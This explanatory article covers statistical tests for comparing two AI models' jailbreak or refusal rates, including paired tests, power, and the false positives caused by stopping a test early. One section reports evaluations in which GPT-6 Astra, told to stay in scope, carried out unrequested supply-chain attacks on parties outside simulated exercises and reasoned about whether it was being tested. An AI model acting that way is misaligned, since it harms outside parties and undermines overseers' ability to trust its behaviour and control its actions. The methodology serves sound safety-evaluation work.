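# Sequential and always-valid tests for comparing two AI models' refusal or jailbreak rates

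## What a comparison of two refusal or jailbreak rates involves

AI companies, government institutes and academic groups test language models by sending them harmful requests and counting how often the models comply. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that a model refuses. A jailbreak is a prompt reworded or padded to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts that work. Evaluators often use these rates to compare a new model with its predecessor, or models from rival companies. Because they can send only a limited number of prompts, part of any gap between two models' rates is due to chance. They use a significance test to judge whether chance alone could explain the gap.

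The usual tests require the evaluator to set the number of prompts before seeing any results. Evaluators who watch the results come in and stop once one model is ahead break this requirement, and they will report nonexistent differences more often than the test's stated error rate allows. Sequential tests are designed for evaluators who check results before testing is finished. Some permit a few checks planned beforehand, and others, called always-valid tests, permit a check after every prompt.

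### From one prompt to a rate

To produce one data point, an evaluator sends a prompt, the model responds, and a judge marks the response 1 or 0. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a second language model, or a few lines of code that search for a stock phrase, and all three make mistakes. The evaluator also has to state which event counts as a 1, because a high rate is good for refusals but bad for jailbreaks.

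The success rate is the number of 1s divided by the number of prompts. It describes only those responses to those prompts. A model that picks its words partly at random may answer some of the same prompts differently next time, and another 500 prompts of the same kind would also change the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose jailbreaking method succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for an older method. The team's method did better in these tests, but calling it superior is a claim about attacks the team never ran. Doctors who report a drug trial make the same kind of claim about patients who weren't in it.

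The observed rate is an estimate of the true rate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set, the super-population, and defines the true rate as the model's average over that whole set. Real benchmarks may not resemble a random draw from any larger set. Under this definition, the observed rate depends on chance both in which prompts are drawn and in how the model happens to answer them.

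For yes-or-no data, Miller measures the combined luck with the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. With 60 successful jailbreaks in 500 prompts, s is 0.12 and the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s, here from roughly 9% to 15%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many prompts.

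### An invented data set

Suppose an evaluator sends 500 jailbreak prompts to each of two models, A and B, and records each model's running total of successful jailbreaks after every 100 prompts. A lower rate is better. The data below are invented.

| Prompts per model | Jailbreaks, model A | Jailbreaks, model B | Rate, A | Rate, B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 6.0 |
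| 200 | 25 | 15 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5.0 |
| 300 | 37 | 24 | 12.3% | 8.0% | 4.3 |
| 400 | 48 | 32 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| 500 | 60 | 40 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 |

B looks safer throughout. Is it?

### Hypotheses and errors

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which is a claim that the evaluator would like to reject. In the simplest case, the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same true rate, and the alternative hypothesis is that their true rates differ.

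The evaluator can make two kinds of error. One is a false win, or type I error, in which she declares that B has the better rate when the true rates are equal or A's is better. The other is missing a true difference. The significance level, alpha, is the highest probability of a false win that the test's design allows, and by convention it is usually 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a stated size. If the true jailbreak rates were 12% and 8%, a single test would have a power of about 56% with 500 prompts per model and about 16% with 100, so finding no difference with 100 prompts would be only weak evidence that the rates are equal.

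The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two models had the same true rate. For a gap of 4 points with 500 prompts per model, the standard z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error, gives a p-value of about 0.035. Since that is below the alpha of 0.05, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. The calculation assumes that the models are equally safe, so the result is not a 3.5% chance that they are, though people often read it that way.

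### Different, better, or no worse

"Which model is safer?" can turn into three distinct statistical questions, and each has its own null hypothesis.

- **Do the rates differ?** The null is that they are equal, and a gap in either direction counts against it. This is a two-sided test.
- **Is the new model better?** The null is that the new model's jailbreak rate is the same as the old model's or higher. Only a gap in the new model's favour counts, which makes the test one-sided.
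- **Is the new model no worse than the old one by more than a stated margin?** The null is that the new model is worse by the margin or more. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can change the result. Suppose B is the new model. At 400 prompts, the two-sided p-value is 0.059, above the 5% threshold, while the one-sided p-value is 0.030, below it. Each p-value is correct for its own test. But an evaluator who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing which model leads has two 5% chances of falsely declaring a winner, so her real alpha is 10%.

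People most often use the wrong test when answering the third question. Suppose the roles in the example are reversed, so that A is the new model. After 100 prompts, A has 13 successful jailbreaks and B has 7, and the difference is not statistically significant. With a sample this small, that result doesn't show that A is no worse, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from A being about 2 points better to A being about 14 points worse.

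By 500 prompts, if that was the planned number, the interval has narrowed to between 0.3 and 7.7 points worse. With a margin of 5 points, A still fails, because its true rate may exceed B's by more than that. With a margin of 10 points, A passes, even though the same data show it is detectably worse than B. The result depends on the margin, which no formula supplies. Someone has to decide how many additional successful attacks are tolerable before the results are in.

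In a release decision, the more serious error is usually to approve a model that is easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. Every user gets the weaker model, and a developer who has published the weights cannot take them back. Holding back a sound model loses time and revenue, but the developer can recover from that. When the null hypothesis is that the rates are equal, alpha limits how often the evaluator reports a difference that does not exist. How often she misses a real deterioration depends instead on the test's power, which may be poor unless she chose the number of prompts with power in mind. In a non-inferiority test, alpha limits the chance of approving a model that is worse by the margin or more, so this test seems better suited to release decisions. For a company that wants to advertise its new model as safer than the last, the more serious error is to claim an improvement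 that does not exist, because that misleads people.

### One hundred more prompts

In the two-sided test, the evaluator has 48 successful jailbreaks against 32 after 400 prompts per model, which gives a p-value of 0.059. Because the result is so close to significance and she has budget left, she runs 100 more prompts per model. The totals become 60 and 40, and the p-value drops to 0.035, although the observed rates are still 12% and 8%.

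She would have stopped and declared B the winner if the p-value at 400 prompts had been 0.04. She therefore had two chances to get a win by luck, but the error rate she quotes holds for only one. The problem is easy to miss because more data is better than less. A colleague who had planned from the start to test only once, at 500 prompts, could validly report the same 0.035. Many people find it absurd that identical data should support different conclusions depending on someone's plans, and a good part of the disagreement over method comes from how seriously they take that reaction.

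Evaluators have good reasons to look at results early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a software tool that ends sampling when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. Stopping because an estimate is precise is much less serious than stopping because B is ahead, but in both cases the amount of data collected depends on the results.

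### A comparison from 2026

Real gaps are sometimes far wider than the invented one. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models. The researchers placed each model in simulated cybersecurity exercises with a defined target and counted the runs in which it went on to a full, unrequested attack on somebody outside the exercise. Each data point has the familiar form, but the prompt is a scenario, the response is a run of up to 200 turns, and the judges are language models whose grading people had checked. The researchers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Astra reached the most severe stage in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% (29.2% and 6.3% in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite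 being told not to*, 2026).

Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times, which implies up to 500 runs per model. Sol's total was probably a little lower, since no whole number of runs out of 500 rounds to 6.3%. If all the runs were independent, the gap of 23 points would be nearly ten standard errors. They are not independent, because five runs of one scenario will tend to agree. But even if the five always agreed, so that each model had only 100 separate results, the gap would still be more than four standard errors, which is too large for luck or early stopping to be a serious explanation.

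The remaining doubts are about what the rates mean. Ten of the 100 scenarios were those on which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, which tilts the comparison against it, though probably not by much. Astra reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs on those ten, and if the headline figure includes those runs, its rate on the other 90 scenarios is still about 27%. Astra also reasoned at length about whether its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over the earlier models. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A "true rate" therefore describes a model with a particular set of prompts and a particular set-up.

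Changing which events are counted can reverse the models' ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another simulation, which covered 54,218 tasks and flagged serious misconduct of any kind 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra does better than Sol on this measure and worse on the earlier one, but the results are consistent because the two simulations counted different events in different situations.

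### The rival positions

The traditional way to handle early looks is to fix the number of prompts in advance and test only once, at the end. Group sequential tests allow a planned set of looks and apply stricter thresholds, so that the chance of a false win over all the looks together stays at alpha. Always-valid tests keep their guarantee under any number of looks and any reason for stopping, but they require stronger evidence. Many Bayesians reject the premise that early looks are a problem, because they hold that the same 1,000 responses provide the same evidence whatever the evaluator intended to do next. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with comparisons of rates that measure different things or measure them badly, which no stopping rule can fix.

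## Fixing the number of prompts and testing once

Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, warns people comparing two versions of a web page not to stop as soon as one is ahead. He tells them to choose a sample size beforehand and stick to it with "near-religious discipline". An evaluator who follows this advice can still watch the results arrive, as long as they don't affect when she stops. Stopping because one model is ahead pushes the rate of false wins above 5%.

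Testing once at the end gives the most power for a given number of prompts. An evaluator who does this can use her whole 5% risk of falsely declaring a winner on that test. If she also wants the option of declaring a winner halfway, she has to use part of the 5% there, so her final threshold must be stricter and she will miss more real differences. Spotify's engineering post *Fixed-Power Designs* makes the same criticism of sequential tests and adds that they bias the estimated effect. A test that stops when the gap looks large tends to stop when chance has inflated it.

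To choose a fixed number of prompts sensibly, the evaluator also has to decide, before she has a result to defend, how large a difference between the models would matter. Outsiders can often check that she kept to that number. If a benchmark has 520 prompts and she reports results for all of them, readers have good reason to think that she didn't stop early, but they might wonder if she reported only 437.

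For many safety benchmarks, early stopping would save very little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes AdvBench and HarmBench as the two most widely cited adversarial benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400. An evaluator can send that many short requests in parallel and read all the results together. This argument is weaker for evaluations like those AISI describes, which use hundreds of millions of tokens.

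### The two-proportion z-test

The test needs only the number of jailbreaks and the number of prompts for each model. In the running example, A has 60 jailbreaks in 500 prompts and B has 40 in 500, so the gap is 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points. The evaluator wants to know how large a gap luck alone would typically produce.

For one model, the square of the standard error is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. When the two sets of results are independent, these squares add. The null hypothesis is that both models have the same rate, and the best estimate of a shared rate comes from pooling the data: 100 jailbreaks in 1,000 responses, or 10%. The standard error of the gap is therefore

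√(0.10 × 0.90/500 + 0.10 × 0.90/500) = 0.0190,

or 1.9 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 0.04/0.0190 = 2.11.

The evaluator can convert z into a p-value because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve more closely as their number grows. If the null hypothesis were true, z would be above 2.11 or below −2.11 about 3.5% of the time, so p = 0.035. The 5% threshold corresponds to z = 1.96, so with 500 prompts per model and rates near 10%, an observed gap must be at least about 3.7 points to be significant. The 95% interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points comes from nearly the same calculation, but uses each model's own rate instead of the pooled one.

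### When jailbreaks are rare

The normal approximation is inaccurate when there are only a handful of jailbreaks. Suppose that five of 100 prompts jailbreak one model and none of 100 jailbreak another. The z-test gives z = 2.26 and p = 0.024, but this p-value is too small. If the models were equally safe, the chance that all five jailbreaks would occur on the first model is about 3%. The chance that all five would occur on the second is the same, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.059.

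That second calculation is Fisher's exact test. It takes the total number of jailbreaks as given and counts the ways chance could divide them between the models, without using a normal curve. *Statistics decrypted* repeats the usual rule, which is to use this test when any cell of the two-by-two table (jailbroken or not, A or B) has an expected count below 5. The expected count is the cell's average count if the null hypothesis were true. With five jailbreaks against none, it is 2.5 jailbreaks per model. In the running example it is 50, so the z-test is fine.

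Fisher's test guarantees that false wins stay at or below 5%, but it usually keeps them well below that, which lowers its power. On the running example it gives p ≈ 0.046 instead of 0.035. The test is this conservative partly because it treats the total number of jailbreaks as fixed, when the evaluator has fixed only the number of prompts. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* describes 70 years of controversy over the test. Boschloo's test (1970) doesn't assume a fixed total and is more powerful, but it takes more computing.

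Confidence intervals have the same problem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) generated 80,000 artificial data sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions from models with known success rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with smaller data sets. If a model is never jailbroken, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so this interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model would always refuse. For 100 refusals out of 100 prompts, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single model, runs from 0% to 3.7%. They recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two models on little data.

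Bowyer and colleagues also decline to name a number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe. They are right to, because the expected number of jailbreaks matters more. With 500 prompts, a 12% rate yields about 60 jailbreaks, which is plenty, but a 0.5% rate yields only two or three. "A few hundred" is therefore an optimistic threshold for rare failures, especially since the simulations spread true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so very few simulated models were as hard to jailbreak as a good real one. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal methods usually suffice when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to run and no worse on large data sets.

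### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

So far the calculations have treated A's results and B's results as two separate samples. If both models received the same 500 prompts, the evaluator can do better with a paired comparison. Suppose the totals break down like this:

| | B jailbroken | B not jailbroken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbroken | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| A not jailbroken | 15 | 425 | 440 |
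| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

McNemar's test uses only the 50 prompts on which the models differed, which statisticians call discordant. If the models had the same true rate, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to go against either of them, like a coin toss. In 50 tosses one expects 25 heads, with a standard deviation of √50/2, or about 3.54. A lost 35 of the 50, which is 10 more than expected, and 10/3.54 = 2.83. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the equivalent short formula, the difference between the two discordant counts over the square root of their sum:

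z = (35 − 15)/√(35 + 15) = 20/√50 = 2.83.

The p-value is 0.005. The z-test gave 0.035 for the same totals, so the evaluator has much stronger evidence without sending another prompt.

The other 450 prompts don't favour either model. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, calls the number of discordant items the effective sample size. That is right for deciding which model is ahead, but the size of the lead also depends on the total number of prompts. A net difference of 20 jailbreaks is 4 percentage points in 500 prompts and 0.4 percentage points in 5,000.

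In his later paper on evaluations, Miller explains the gain with a formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n.

Here x_A is the average result A would get if a given prompt were sent to it many times, and x_B is the same for B. The covariance Cov is positive when the prompts that tend to defeat A also tend to defeat B. Some prompts are stronger attacks than others, so in an unpaired comparison, the luck of drawing a strong or weak set adds noise to both rates. In a paired comparison, much of that luck affects both models equally and cancels.

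In the running example, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated gap by 45%. Of the 500 prompts, 25 jailbreak both models, compared with about five (12% of 8% of 500) if the models' weaknesses were unrelated. The covariance is 25/500 − 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0404. The variance per prompt is 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1792 without pairing, and subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.0984. The 95% interval for the gap shrinks from 0.3–7.7 percentage points to roughly 1.25–6.75. An unpaired comparison would need about 910 prompts per model to be as precise.

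Miller calls this reduction "free" and expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. That expectation seems reasonable for most benchmarks, but it could fail if a benchmark mixed attacks tuned against A with attacks tuned against B, since each set would mainly defeat its own target. The covariance would then be negative, making the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. The evaluator should still use the paired standard error, because the unpaired one would overstate her certainty.

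McNemar's test comes in several versions, and software doesn't always use the best one. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-win rates of five tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The simple formula above exceeded its 5% limit in 29% of the scenarios, but only slightly, reaching 5.37% at worst. The exact version, which uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal curve, never exceeded the limit, but its false-win rate averaged only 2%, so it wastes power. Fagerland and colleagues favour the mid-p version, a compromise that subtracts the probability of the exact observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. It stayed below 5% in every scenario and was almost as powerful as the simple formula.

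On the running example, the exact test gives p = 0.0066 and the mid-p version gives 0.0046, so the choice hardly matters, but it can in closer cases. In one medical example that Fagerland and colleagues reanalyse, with 161 cancer patients, the simple formula gives 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library for comparing language models that uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and a "continuity-corrected" formula above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting either. An evaluator who uses the library will declare few false wins but will miss some real differences.

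A paired test requires each model's result on every prompt. Developers often publish only the totals, so outsiders can run only the unpaired test. Chandrahas ran the unpaired test on nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for comparing 36 pairs of models. Some of those three might have been significant in a paired test using the results for each question.

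The evaluator should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before she sees the results. If she runs both and reports the smaller p-value, she has two chances at a false positive, even though she never stopped early.

### Choosing the number of prompts

A fixed plan is only as good as its number. The two-sided test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But the observed gap varies around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time it has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. More prompts shrink the standard error, and the evaluator needs enough of them to make the true gap about 2.8 standard errors wide. Solving for n gives

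n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_A − p_B)²,

where p_A and p_B are the two true rates and p is their average. There are two square roots because the threshold assumes equal rates, while the chance of passing it depends on the actual ones. For 12% against 8%, the formula gives about 882 prompts per model.

Miller's 2010 article gives a version that is easier to remember, n = 16σ²/δ², where δ is the gap and σ² is p(1 − p). With p = 10% and a gap of 4 points, n = 900. The 16 is roughly twice the square of 2.8. Because δ is squared, detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many prompts.

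The 500 prompts in the running example were too few to reliably detect a gap of this size, since they gave a power of about 56%. The p-value of 0.035 is still valid, but the evaluator's estimate of the gap may be too large, because with 500 prompts only observed gaps of about 3.7 points or more reach significance. If the true gap were 2 points, every significant result in the right direction would exaggerate it.

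The number of prompts a paired test needs depends on how often the models disagree. The smallest gap it can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 √(d/n), where d is the share of discordant prompts and n is the total number of prompts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* applies this formula to two systems that differed on 35 of 200 questions and finds that the comparison could detect only gaps of 8.3 points or more. In the running example, d is 10%, so a test with 500 prompts can detect a gap of about 4 points, and about 490 paired prompts give the same power as 882 unpaired ones.

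Nobody knows d until the results are in, so the evaluator has to guess it from earlier models, and the guess matters a good deal. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a twelve-language benchmark with 322 test items, calculates the detectable gap at a stricter alpha of 1% as 3.3 points for two systems that differ on 3% of the items and 9.5 points for two that differ on 25%. A new version of a model probably shares most of its predecessor's weaknesses, so detecting a gap of a given size between the two should take fewer prompts than detecting the same gap between models from rival companies.

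When a benchmark has too few prompts, the evaluator can also send each one several times. Part of the variance comes from the model's random choice of words, and averaging K answers per prompt divides that part by K. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to about 7.5. Even an unlimited number of answers could not bring it below about 6.6 points, because the variation between questions remains. All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, and Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, finds that ordinary intervals are too narrow when many problems share a template.

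### From 1% to 0.5%

Many more prompts are needed when jailbreaks are rare. In July 2026, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculated that to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%, a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model and a two-sided test about 4,670.

For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the variances are 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975. Their sum divided by the squared gap between the rates, 0.000025, is 595. A two-sided test multiplies this by (1.96 + 0.842)², or about 7.85, which gives 4,670 prompts per model. A one-sided test uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, so the multiplier is about 6.18 and the result is 3,679.

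Existing benchmarks fall far short of this. Kaur simulated 8,000 evaluations for each benchmark and found that they detected the halving 22.6% of the time with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% of the time with HarmBench's 400. The one-sided normal formula gives slightly higher figures, 24% and 20%, probably because the normal approximation is less accurate when counts are small. With AdvBench, an evaluator would expect only about five harmful responses from one model and two or three from the other. By either calculation, a developer who had halved the harm rate would usually find "no significant difference".

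None of the eight test suites that Kaur examined reached 80% power at these rates. The largest, with 2,100 items, reached 59.3%. When the starting rate was 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites had enough power to detect a halving. These figures depend on assumed harm rates, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative", and some of the suites don't measure harmful responses at all. In one, 250 items test whether a model refuses safe requests. Regardless of these details, a few hundred prompts cannot reliably separate two models that both fail about once in a hundred attempts.

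Pairing helps most when every prompt that jailbreaks the safer model also jailbreaks the other, and the models differ on only 0.5% of prompts. Even then, a one-sided paired test would need more than 1,200 prompts, over twice as many as AdvBench contains.

Showing that a single model's rate is low is much easier. Kaur calculates that no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts would put a model's rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, if the prompts are independent. A developer could therefore use AdvBench to show that a model rarely fails on prompts of this kind, but still be unable to show that it fails less often than its predecessor.

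### What the commitment costs

Even Miller finds a fixed sample size frustrating. He writes that if a new web page is very successful, its owner will want to adopt it immediately, just as medical researchers want to act quickly when a drug seems to be working. He recommends sequential or Bayesian designs to readers who "really want to do this stuff right", but defends the fixed sample as the safe choice until their software supports those designs.

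The waste is greatest when each run is expensive and the gap turns out to be wide. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates of the most severe attack were 29% and 6%. Fewer than 50 independent runs per model would have detected that gap with 80% power, but nobody knew beforehand that it would be so wide. An evaluator who plans for a gap of 4 points has to run 882 prompts per model even if the first 50 show a clear difference.

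She also has to guess the rates before she can calculate n. If she expects 12% and 8% but the true rates are 32% and 28%, detecting the same 4-point gap takes more than twice as many prompts. Spotify proposes a "fixed-power design" to avoid this guess. The experimenter starts without a fixed sample size, keeps re-estimating the required size from the data, and stops once she has passed it. For jailbreak rates, she could have a colleague report only the two models' combined rate, which is enough to update n without revealing which model is ahead.

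The rule is hardest to keep when a result just misses significance, as with the p-value of 0.059 at 400 prompts per model in the running example. If 400 was the planned number, the evaluator has to report that the difference is not significant. She can publish the interval, which runs from B being 8.1 points better to B being 0.1 points worse, and she can run a separate test on fresh prompts.

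## How repeated looks produce false wins

Suppose the evaluator in the running example doesn't fix the number of prompts in advance. She tests the two models in batches of 100 prompts each. After every batch, she runs the z-test on all the results so far, and she stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05.

| Prompts per model | Gap in points | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.41 | 0.157 |
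| 200 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 0.096 |
| 300 | 4.3 | 1.76 | 0.079 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 1.89 | 0.059 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 2.11 | 0.035 |

At the fifth look she declares B the winner. Each p-value would be valid for a single planned test, but five looks raise the probability of declaring a winner between two equally safe models to about 14%.

### Why the risk grows with each look

If 1,000 evaluators each ran a comparison like hers on two models with the same true jailbreak rate, luck alone would produce a significant gap in about 50 of the comparisons after 100 prompts. If all 1,000 carried on, about 50 would also be significant at 200 prompts, about 30 of them for the first time. About 80 evaluators would therefore have declared a winner by the second look, and about 140 by the fifth.

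If nobody had stopped early, only about 50 of the 1,000 would have been significant at 500 prompts, and about 90 of those 140 leads would have faded. An evaluator who stops at the first significant result never finds out whether her lead would have faded too. She accepts a lucky high point as final but sends more prompts after an unlucky low point.

The second look adds about 30 false wins instead of another 50 because the two looks share data. Half of the results at 200 prompts are the results she already had at 100. If z₁ is the score for the first batch and z₂ is the score for the second batch alone, the combined score is close to

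z = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The combined score is therefore correlated with the first one. The correlation between the score at m prompts and the score at a later look at n prompts is √(m/n), which is 0.71 for looks at 100 and 200 prompts and 0.89 for looks at 400 and 500. If the scores were uncorrelated, the risk of a false win across two looks would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. For looks at 100 and 200 prompts, the correlation lowers that risk to about 8%.

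Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic calculations in 1969. The middle column below comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978), which assumes equally spaced looks, a two-sided 5% threshold at each look, and normally distributed data. The last column shows what the risk would be if every look used entirely new data.

| Number of looks | Risk of a false win | Risk if looks were uncorrelated |
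|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

These risks count a false win for either model. They are about half as large if the evaluator would stop only for a lead by B.

Other sources mostly agree with Pocock. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 unadjusted looks and got false positives 37.6% of the time. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used guideline for reporting medical trials, is an exception. It gives a risk of about 19% for five interim analyses, which is probably a mistake. Even if a final analysis brought the total to six looks, the risk would have to be between Pocock's 14% for five looks and 19% for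 ten. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* also gives nearly 20% for ten looks.

The risk of a false win depends on the number and spacing of the looks, and hardly at all on the total number of prompts. Looking after every 100 prompts up to 10,000 carries about the same risk as looking after every five prompts up to 500, because both involve 100 equally spaced looks.

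### Yes-or-no results

Pocock says that broadly similar figures hold for other kinds of data, but the figures overstate the risk for an evaluator who tests after every prompt, because the first few looks at yes-or-no results cannot produce a win. If a coin comes up heads five times out of five, the two-sided p-value is still 0.0625.

Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) checked the 1969 table for this case by simulation. The program tossed a fair coin up to 150 times, tested for bias after each toss, and repeated this 10,000 times for each maximum length. At the 5% level, the test wrongly found bias in about 6% of runs by the 10th toss, 17% by the 50th, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th.

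These results apply directly to McNemar's test, which in the running example amounts to 50 coin tosses. An evaluator who ran the exact test once, after all 50 tosses, would have about a 3% risk of a false win. If she ran it after each toss and stopped at the first significant result, her risk would be about 17%.

Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2022), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, report simulations in which Fisher's exact test, which is usually conservative, also exceeds its stated error rate when people stop testing when they see a good result. Using a conservative test therefore does not solve the problem of repeated looks.

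### What happens with unlimited looks

The last row of Pocock's table follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. Suppose the two models are equally safe and the evaluator recalculates z after every prompt, forever. At any one sample size z is unlikely to be large, but over time it wanders. The theorem describes how far it wanders. With probability 1,

lim sup z/√(2 ln ln n) = 1,

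where n is the number of prompts per model and ln is the natural logarithm. In words, if the evaluator draws a curve slightly below √(2 ln ln n), z will climb above it again and again, however long she continues. If she draws one slightly above, z will eventually stop crossing it.

The curve has no upper limit, so z must eventually exceed 1.96, or any other fixed threshold. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) state in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who stops the first time p falls to alpha or below, with no limit on the sample size, has a 100% chance of a false win. A stricter fixed threshold only delays this. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant significance requirement works when a test has no upper limit on its length. The requirement must become stricter as the data accumulate.

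The curve rises extremely slowly, though. It is at 1.97 after 1,000 prompts and 2.29 after a million, and it does not reach 3 until n is around 10³⁹. These values are rough guides, since the theorem is about the limit, but they show why the certainty of an eventual false win matters little for a benchmark of 500 prompts, where the 14% risk from five looks matters much more.

The risk of a false win keeps rising each time the sample doubles. The correlation between two looks depends only on the ratio of their sample sizes, so going from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 adds as much new random variation, relative to the old, as going from 100 to 200. In Pocock's figures for ten looks or more, each doubling of the number of looks produces a false win in roughly 8% of the evaluations that had not yet had one. Each doubling takes more prompts than the last, but an evaluator with unlimited prompts can always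 complete another.

### Independent prompts do not prevent it

Repeated looks can produce false wins even when the prompts are independent. All the figures above, including the 100% from Johari and colleagues, are based on the assumption of independence.

The error comes from how the evaluator chose her sample size. The p-value of 0.035 is calculated as if every repetition of the evaluation would run to 500 prompts. Under her rule, she would have stopped many repetitions at 100 or 200 prompts and declared a winner because of a lucky lead. The p-value doesn't count those wins. (Many Bayesians deny that imaginary repetitions should count.) Patra and Jha therefore classify a sample size chosen in response to the data as a monitoring problem, which better sampling would not fix. More varied prompts would not fix it either. Very similar prompts cause a separate error, and an evaluator can easily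 make both.

### Three reasons for stopping

The simplest form of optional stopping, shown in the table at the start, is to stop at the first significant lead. The effect on the error rate is the same whatever the evaluator's motive. Turner and colleagues discuss SWEPIS, a Swedish trial of when to induce labour in late pregnancy, which its organisers stopped early because of harm to patients. That may well have been the right decision, but they based it on a p-value designed for a fixed sample, so it is very hard to say how strong the evidence was. An evaluator who stops early because a new model looks alarmingly easy to jailbreak has the same problem.

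An evaluator can also add prompts after a near miss, as she did earlier when 400 prompts per model gave z = 1.89. If she adds 100 more, the new total is approximately

z at 500 = √0.8 × 1.89 + √0.2 × z for the new batch.

She needs a z of at least 0.61 from the new batch to reach 1.96, which happens 27% of the time even if the models are equally safe. In the running example, the last 100 prompts produced 12 jailbreaks of A and 8 of B, which alone gives z = 0.94 and a p-value of 0.35. That is weak evidence by itself, but it was enough to turn a non-significant result into a significant one.

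How much this raises the risk of a false win depends on what she would have done with other results. If she would extend the test once, from 400 to 500, and only when the first p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, her overall risk is about 6%. If she would extend it once after any non-significant result, the risk is about 7%. These increases are small. The larger problem is that nobody can calculate the risk without a rule for extending the test, and evaluators rarely write one down. Someone who has extended a test once after a near miss might do it again after the next.

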